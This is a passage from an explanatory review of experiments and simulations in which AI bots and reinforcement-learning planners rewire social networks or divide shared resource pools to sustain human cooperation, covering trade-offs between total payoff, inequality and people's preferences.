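Bots that played the game but did not offer to change links made little difference, whether they always cooperated or played tit-for-tat. Each bot could directly influence only one person's payoff, and that person had more than four human neighbours on average. A bot that helped its person leave defectors could affect whom that person cooperated with in every later round.

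Some of the increase from 60.4% may be due to chance, because those groups happened to start below the 68.2% average across conditions. But they finished well above that average. The increase also appeared in another condition where people knew which neighbours were bots and which suggestions came from them.

*Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks* found, by contrast, that people helped less when they knew their network contained bots, largely because they considered bots less deserving of help. The results may differ because Shirado and Christakis's bots mainly changed links between people, so people could benefit from the suggestions without feeling they owed the bots anything.

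Conciliation towards defectors seems to work only if something limits how many defectors each cooperator has to support. In one of the two experiments, bots that introduced people, including defectors, to cooperators did badly. They never offered to remove links, so cooperators could accumulate free-riding neighbours. In the other, a trained, conciliatory planner did best, but it also broke links and became more protective over time.

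McKee and colleagues modelled their clustering planner on the 2020 bots, but cooperation fell to 61.2% instead of rising as it had in the 2020 study. Their experiment had half as many rounds, recruited people from a different website and had no cooperative bots among the players. Conciliation did better in the direct comparison, but the final cooperation rates in the two studies' best conditions, 77.7% and 79.4%, are too similar to show which approach is better in general.

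Clustering can help reciprocity. When bots helped people cut links to defectors, cooperators gradually came to earn more than defectors, which gave even selfish people a reason to cooperate. However, Shirado and Christakis warn that tightly knit clusters could encourage groupthink and echo chambers, and Everall (2023) cites evidence that linking people who disagree can speed up collective action under some conditions.

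Cutting links also supports cooperation only when some agents already cooperate. In *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023) simulated two learning agents that could cooperate or defect and could also disconnect from each other. When both learned from scratch, the option to disconnect did not produce cooperation. When one always cooperated and both could change the link in every round, cooperation emerged and survived. About two thirds of people cooperate at the start of these network games, which may be why cutting links supports cooperation among people.

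### How the number of links affects cooperation

More links raise the group's total payoff if behaviour stays the same, but they can also make people less willing to cooperate. Shirado and Christakis found that people were less likely to cooperate when they had more neighbours and more likely to do so when more of those neighbours cooperated. Leaving a defector gives a person fewer neighbours and a larger share who cooperate, and both changes favour cooperation.

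The designer faces a trade-off between the number of links and the cooperation rate. Groups that received new links to cooperators ended with 31.7% cooperation, compared with 79.4% in groups that cut links to defectors. If cooperators and defectors have equally many neighbours, the groups that received new links would need 2.5 times as many links to earn the same total. Bots that offered to cut links reduced the number of links at first, but by the last round their groups had about as many as groups without bots.

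Evolutionary models also predict that cooperation is harder with more neighbours. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, modelled people who imitate successful neighbours in a network where everyone has k neighbours. When payoffs influence imitation only weakly, cooperation is favoured over defection if

b/c > k.

In the network game, the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) is 2, so this rule predicts that cooperation would be favoured only if each person had fewer than two neighbours. Groups guided by the trained planner kept cooperating in much denser networks, so real people must be doing more than copying whoever earns most.

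Fu and colleagues then replaced a random share of the network's members with AI agents, which either behaved much like tit-for-tat players or were "neutral" and gave nothing. Even neutral agents could increase cooperation, because they left each person with fewer neighbours who could exploit them. With k = 4 and b/c = 3.5, cooperation became favoured when at least 5% of members were tit-for-tat-like agents or at least 17% were neutral agents. Cooperation peaked when agents made up between 40% and 50% of members, then declined at higher shares because the agents separated cooperators from one another.

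For tit-for-tat-like agents, the minimum share is

(kc/b − 1)/(k − 1).

This may help explain why tit-for-tat bots failed in Shirado and Christakis's experiment. People had 5.4 neighbours on average, including one bot, so about 18% of a person's neighbours were bots. With b/c = 2, the formula requires bots to make up about 39%. The comparison is rough, because the model assumes equal numbers of neighbours and random placement, and Fu and colleagues did not test the model on people.

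AI members may respond to networks differently from people. A fixed network can help people keep cooperating, but *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (2024) found that it did not help language models of that time. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) had eight language-model agents play a game with the same costs and benefits as in the human experiments, and let them change their links. In groups that mixed four small models, Mistral cooperated at least 94% of the time in every type of network and Phi3 at most 37%. A planner fitted to people could misjudge members whose behaviour depends so little on the network.

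Overall cooperation in the mixed groups was 76% in random networks, compared with 66% and 70% in two other types. Fardnia and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the random structure. But the random networks also started with the fewest links (2.5 neighbours per agent, compared with 6.25 and 3.5), so their lower density could explain the difference equally well. The study was small, and its models are weak by current standards.

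### When the best network makes one member lose

A planner that maximizes only total reward may recommend a network that no group could sustain. *Nudging cooperation among agents in an experimental social network* (Jensen, Busch and colleagues, 2023) studied groups of 25 people who each needed to find a specific expert among the others. People earned 10 points for finding their expert. They lost 1 point for each inquiry they sent, which told the recipient what they needed and knew. Replying with useful information was the cooperative act, because the replier also lost 1 point and got no immediate benefit.

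The network that earns the group the most points is a star, in which everyone else sends one inquiry to the same person, who answers them all. Under the game's rules, each of the 24 outer members gains 9 points per round. The central person gains 10 points from finding their own expert but loses 24 by replying, a net loss of 14, which leaves the group with 202 points. Jensen and colleagues rejected this network because they did not expect the central person to go along with it.

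The researchers instead suggested six contacts to each person, in a pattern that treated everyone alike. If everyone followed it, the 25 people would earn 250 points and spend 150 on inquiries, leaving 100 before they spent any on replies. The researchers therefore gave up more than half of the possible total for an arrangement that people had more reason to maintain.

Over 51 rounds, people who had seen the suggestions earned almost twice as much as those who had not. They sent about a third more inquiries, but people in both conditions sent 81% to 87% of the useful replies they could have sent. The suggestions thus raised total earnings by increasing communication, without making people more willing to answer. Each condition had only two groups, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

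### What the experiments leave untested

Jensen and colleagues removed their suggestions after five rounds, but people continued to send about half of their inquiries to the suggested contacts, so early recommendations can have lasting effects. McKee and colleagues kept their planner active throughout the game, so nobody knows whether cooperation would have survived without it. Without the planner, the links would have remained, unlike the payments in Baumann's experiments with learning agents, but people might gradually have noticed that defectors were still earning more than cooperators.

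Effects may also carry over to other relationships. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) found that people who interacted with a bot later cooperated less with a new human partner. Partners that played tit-for-tat increased later cooperation, while uncooperative bots reduced it. These bots were partners rather than planners, but the result is a reason to measure people's behavior both while an AI system is present and after it is removed.

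People might also exploit a planner once they understand it. Suppose that, under the encouragement rule, a player with eight cooperating neighbours defects in the first round and cooperates from then on. The player gains 0.40 immediately. The rule recommends breaking each link with a probability of 4.8%, so the player loses 0.38 links on average if everyone accepts. Even if those links never return, the player loses only about 0.27 over the remaining 14 rounds. The player therefore earns more by defecting early, unless the neighbours retaliate. If many people worked this out, the planner would soon have few cooperators to connect them to. The simulated players could not learn the planner's policy, and people had only 15 rounds to do so.

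In larger networks, a planner would have to limit each person's links, because a cooperator in a fully connected group of 1,000 would spend almost 50 points per round. McKee and colleagues point out that similar neural networks can handle millions of members, but this shows only that the computation is feasible. Another possible difficulty is that long-range links can help defection spread to distant groups of cooperators, as *NetworkGames* (2025) found in a simulation with language-model agents.

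Several extensions from 2026 use only simulations, and none tests the trained planner on new groups of people. *Speaking of Opinions* (2026) describes a protocol for changing links that also led to core–periphery networks, whatever the starting network. In *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026), a language model observes a simulated population and designs ways to influence it. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) trains a similar planner to allocate resources instead of links.

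Participants in the 2023 experiment could refuse any recommendation, and McKee and colleagues propose also letting people opt out of a planner altogether. However, someone can accept a link without agreeing to the planner's goal. The experiment did not test whether groups would choose to have such a planner, or whether cooperators would keep accepting its recommendations if they knew that the defectors they were helping earned more than they did. The encouragement rule would make these questions easier to study because it is simple enough to explain to everyone before they decide.

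## AI planners that divide a shared resource

People can refuse a planner's link recommendations, but a planner that divides a shared resource controls part of their income. It can favour people who give something back and withhold resources from those who don't. But if it withholds too much, people lose the means to cooperate.

### The repeated trust game

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, studied this problem in a game for four people. A pool starts with 200 points. In each round, a planner offers part of the pool to each player, who decides how much to keep and returns the rest. The returned points grow by 40% and go back into the pool, which can hold at most 200 points. The game ends after 40 rounds, or earlier if the pool runs out. The players don't know the number of rounds. Any points left in the pool at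 the end are lost, so group reward is the total that the players keep.

Players cooperate by returning points, since each point a player gives up adds 1.4 to a pool that everyone draws on. If the players keep the whole pool in the first round, they get 200 points and the game ends. If they return about 71% (1/1.4) of every offer, the pool refills completely, and they can keep about 57 points per round, or 2,286 over 40 rounds.

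Koster and colleagues first tested three simple rules. Each rule divides the whole pool, equally in the first round and afterwards by the formula

eᵢ = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × cᵢ/C,

where eᵢ is the offer to player i, R is the size of the pool, cᵢ is what player i returned in the previous round, and C is what all four returned. Shares are equal if w = 1, proportional to past returns if w = 0, and mixed if w = 0.5.

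*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024, preprint) includes a screen from one round. Each of the four players received 50 points, and they returned 14, 0, 0 and 28. They kept 158 points in total. The 42 points they returned were multiplied by 1.4, so the pool fell to 58.8. The table shows how each rule would divide this pool in the next round.

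| Player | Returned | Equal shares | Mixed shares | Proportional shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14.70 | 17.15 | 19.60 |
| 2 | 0 | 14.70 | 7.35 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 14.70 | 7.35 | 0 |
| 4 | 28 | 14.70 | 26.95 | 39.20 |

### How the simple rules fail

Equal shares encourage free-riding. A player who returns 1 point adds 1.4 points to the pool but gets back only 0.35 points in the next round. In the example, players 2 and 3 kept everything, yet they are offered as much in the next round as player 4, who returned more than half.

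Proportional shares remove this incentive. As long as the pool isn't full, a player's next offer is 1.4 times what that player returned, whatever the others do. In effect, the rule turns the pool into four private accounts that each grow by 40%.

A player who returns nothing even once will never receive another offer. Returning too little has the same effect more slowly. If a player returns half of every offer, the offers shrink by 30% per round and fall from 50 points to less than 1 in about 11 rounds. Players could return only whole points, so someone offered less than 1 had to keep it and received no more offers. Koster and colleagues call this a poverty trap.

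Players can drop out without lowering the group's total, because one remaining player can keep 57 points per round, as much as four cooperating players can keep between them.

The table shows what happened in 40 groups under each rule, and in 40 more under the trained planner described below.

| How the pool was divided | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that ended with all four players active | Gini coefficient |
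|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed shares | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional shares | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Trained planner | 65% | probably 55% | just over 0.2 |

Equal shares produced the smallest total. The low inequality under equal and mixed shares mostly reflects games that collapsed and left everyone with little.

The 55% for the trained planner is uncertain. Koster and colleagues write that 65% of its games lasted to the end and "55% of these" had all four players, but 65% of 40 games is 26, and no whole number of games out of 26 rounds to 55%. They probably mean 22 of all 40 games. The preprint and the published article give the same figures. The preprint's main text gives the growth factor as 1.4 and the article gives 0.4, but both versions multiply returned points by 1.4.

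### A planner trained on the total

To train the planner, Koster and colleagues first simulated players with neural networks, which they trained on 537 earlier games to predict how much a person would return, given the current offers, the size of the pool and the history of the game. The planner then learned by trial and error to maximise the total that four simulated players kept over 40 rounds. Its reward didn't include equality or the number of active players.

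With new groups of people, the planner produced a total about 150% greater than that of proportional shares, the best of the simple rules. The pool didn't last significantly longer, but more players stayed active. Among the games that lasted to the end, groups that kept more tended to be more equal under the planner and less equal under proportional shares.

No group can keep more than about 2,430 points in 40 rounds. If the planner's groups kept 2.5 times as much as the groups with proportional shares, the proportional groups must have averaged less than 1,000 points, even though 60% of them still had someone playing at the end. The groups that lasted must therefore have kept much less than the pool could have supported. In simulations by Koster and colleagues, a player left alone tended to return more than was needed to refill the pool, so some of the growth was wasted.

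The planner divided the pool more equally when it was large and, when it was small, favoured players who returned more. To check that the size of the pool caused this difference, the researchers gave the planner false sizes. When they understated the size by 90%, its offers were about as unequal as proportional shares. When they overstated it, its offers were more equal.

The planner also excluded defectors briefly, usually for one to five rounds, and then made them a more generous offer. Koster and colleagues compare this to forgiving versions of tit-for-tat. They suggest that the planner used generous offers to coax players into cooperating, because its offers were more closely related to what players returned in the same round than to what they had returned before. This is weak evidence, since players can't return more than they are offered. The planner sometimes excluded people who had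 just returned a large amount, so it didn't reciprocate consistently.

### Why maximising the total led to conditional offers

A planner with the same objective that planned only one round ahead would do the opposite and give everything to the players who return nothing, because the group's reward is what players keep. In the example, players 2 and 3 would get all 58.8 points, and the game would end.

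Over a longer period, the planner does better by favouring players who return points. Suppose it moves 10 points from a player who would keep them all to one who returns 80%. The group keeps 8 fewer points in this round, but the pool gains 11.2 for later rounds. This can raise the total even if the defector never changes. In the donation game, by contrast, withholding help is worthwhile only if it persuades the partner to cooperate for long enough (the qL > 1 condition).

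The limit on the pool explains why the planner was also generous. Suppose the pool is full at 200 points, one player (the cooperator) returns 90% of any offer, and the other three return nothing. If the cooperator receives all 200 points, the 180 they return would grow to 252, but the pool can hold only 200. The group keeps 20 points. If the cooperator receives 159 points and the other three share 41, the pool still refills and the group keeps 57.

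Because the pool has a limit, the planner can include defectors when the pool is full without reducing future offers, and some of them may start to cooperate. When the pool is low, every point given to a defector slows the pool's recovery. A planner designed only to maximize the total therefore has a reason to give defectors more when the pool is full than when it is low. Without a limit on the pool, giving to defectors would reduce future offers more, and the same objective might produce much less equality.

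The planner also needed an accurate model of how people respond to offers. The simulated players closely predicted the totals, inequality and number of active players in the new groups. They also predicted how people would behave under a rule that was not in their training data.

The reciprocity in this game is between each player and the planner, because players can't reward or punish one another. The planner was present in every round, so the experiments don't show whether people would have kept cooperating without it.

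### A simple rule that people preferred

The new rule imitates the planner's most important behaviour. It uses the same formula as before, but lets w depend on the size of the pool:

w = (R/200)²².

Koster and colleagues chose an exponent of 22 because it gave the highest total with simulated players. The rule is close to proportional until the pool is nearly full, as the table shows.

| Pool | Weight on equal shares (w) | Offer to a player who returned nothing |
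|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 |
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.07 |

An excluded player can return something only after receiving at least 1 point, which requires a pool of about 169. In the earlier example, the pool had fallen to 58.8. If players 1 and 4 then return 90% of every offer, the pool reaches 187 after five rounds, and players 2 and 3 each receive about 10 points. If the rule included them again sooner, it would offer them too little for them to contribute much.

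In a second experiment, with 40 groups per method, the simple rule and the trained planner both produced larger totals than proportional shares, with no significant difference between the two. The simple rule produced less inequality than the planner. Koster and colleagues then trained a second planner on data from 990 games, including games under the first planner and the simple rule. In a third experiment, with 80 groups per method, this planner produced a larger total than the simple rule but more inequality. In simulations, adding a penalty for inequality to the planner's reward lowered the total. Raising the total had reduced inequality compared with proportional shares, but beyond a certain point the two goals conflicted.

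Players earned more under the second planner but preferred the simple rule. They rated it as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more willing to play under it again. Part of this preference may come from the instructions, which explained how the simple rule worked but told players only that the planner aimed to make them as much money as possible, though being easy to explain is one of the advantages of a simple rule.

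### Maximising votes instead

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) trained an earlier planner to win votes in a four-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6. One player received 10 coins per round, and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10. The planner decided how to divide the pot. Each group played ten rounds under the planner and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to use in a final set of rounds. The planner had trained on simulated players who were more likely to vote for whichever rule paid them more relative to their starting coins.

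The table shows how three rival rules would divide a pot of 17.6 coins if the richer player contributed 5 of 10 coins and the other players each contributed both of their coins. The last column shows the share of votes the planner received against each rule in the experiment, across all starting amounts.

| Rival rule: pot divided | Richer player receives | Each other player receives | Votes for the planner |
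|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the fraction of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 | 54.5% |

The planner's policy was closest to the last of these rules, but it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. So the planner trained on votes learned to redistribute and to penalise free-riders, as did the one trained on total payoff. In the most unequal groups, it did not reliably beat the last rule. The planner won 62.4% of votes against people who had practised dividing the pot and earned £2 per vote.

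The two objectives can still favour different policies. In the trust game, the players' ratings suggest that the simple rule would have won a vote against the second planner, even though the planner produced a larger total. Three players can also outvote the fourth. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a planner trained on votes could favour a majority at the expense of a minority, and suggest adding protections for minorities to its objective.

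### Dividing resources in a network

Many shared resources are local, and people may draw on several at once. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* models this with 50 simulated players in a network. Each player is at the centre of a pool shared with their neighbours. Cooperators contribute to every pool they belong to, the contributions grow, and the planner divides each pool among its members. Players copy neighbours who earn more, but they can't cooperate if they have too few resources to contribute, so this model also has a poverty trap.

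Equal shares again left almost no cooperation or resources. Proportional shares kept cooperation at about 50%, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. A planner rewarded only for the players' average resources raised cooperation to nearly 100% in networks with a few highly connected members, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3. Much of the remaining inequality came from the network, because well-connected players belong to more pools. Even if everyone cooperates and every pool is divided equally, the Gini coefficient in these networks is about 0.28.

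The planner did not find this policy from the reward alone. In eight training runs without guidance, cooperation averaged 5%. The researchers then had the planner start by imitating equal shares, proportional shares and a version of the simple rule from the trust game, and gradually removed this guidance. Seven of eight runs then reached more than 90% cooperation, but no run reached that level when the simple rule was left out. Mistakes early in a game can cause a collapse that is hard to reverse, so an unguided planner rarely encounters the rewards of sustained cooperation. Agents that share a reward can likewise fail to discover cooperation even when the group objective favours it.

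The trained planner was also unstable in some long runs. The researchers tested it on new networks for 20,000 steps, compared with 200 in training. In two of the four types of network, cooperation and resources rose at first and later declined, while inequality increased. A simpler rule based on the planner's behaviour remained stable in all four. It combined proportional shares, equal shares and letting a pool's central player keep the contents. The mix depended on local resources and the central player's number of neighbours.

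These results show that the poverty trap and the benefits of flexible sharing can extend to networks, but they do not show that people would respond as the simulated players did.

### When people differ from the simulated players

A planner trained on simulated players may fail if real people behave differently. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review of AI methods for designing rules for dividing resources, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) point out that people's decisions can be noisy and short-sighted, and that people may prefer equal shares even when contributions were unequal. They warn that results from simulated economies are valid only to the extent that the model fits real data.

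To test this in the Democratic AI study, Koster and colleagues trained a second planner in the same way as the first, but with simulated players who learned to maximise their own earnings instead of imitating people. It learned to pay most of the pot to the three poorer players. When real people played, the richer player soon stopped contributing, which hurt everyone. The group's total reward was lower than under the original planner, and only 42.8% of 736 participants voted for the second one. When all four players started with the same amount, the two planners did about equally well.

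This result also suggests a limit on how far a vote-maximising planner can favour the majority. The three poorer players lost out because they depended on the richer player's contributions. This limit would not protect a minority whose contributions the others didn't need.

The evidence for the simulated players is better in the trust game, but it covers a narrow range of conditions. All the participants came from the United Kingdom or the United States. In a fourth experiment, Koster and colleagues had groups play three games in a row, each lasting at least 25 rounds. The total rose from the first game to the third under the second planner but fell under proportional shares, even though players were told in the instructions that the pool would last if everyone kept 29% of each offer.

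People with more experience might still learn to exploit a forgiving planner. If the pool is full and everyone returns the sustainable share, a player offered 50 points keeps about 14. Someone who keeps all 50 gains an extra 36, or about what a cooperator keeps in two and a half rounds. Defecting therefore leaves a player ahead if the planner excludes them for only one or two rounds before returning to normal offers, but not if it excludes them for three or more, ignoring the more generous offer that may follow. The first planner's exclusions usually last one to five rounds, so only some are long enough to cancel the gain. The rising totals over three games suggest that few people exploited the second planner in that time, but people would have far longer to learn if a planner were in permanent use.

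People's responses can also weaken with time. In another common-pool experiment, *From self-interest to collective action* (Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues, 2025) found that a default of taking little from the pool reduced how much people took, but only temporarily. A planner that adjusts its offers every round may be less vulnerable to this weakening than a fixed default, provided its model of people stays accurate. One way to keep the model accurate is to retrain it on games in which people have already responded to an earlier planner, as Koster and colleagues did with the simulated players for their second planner.
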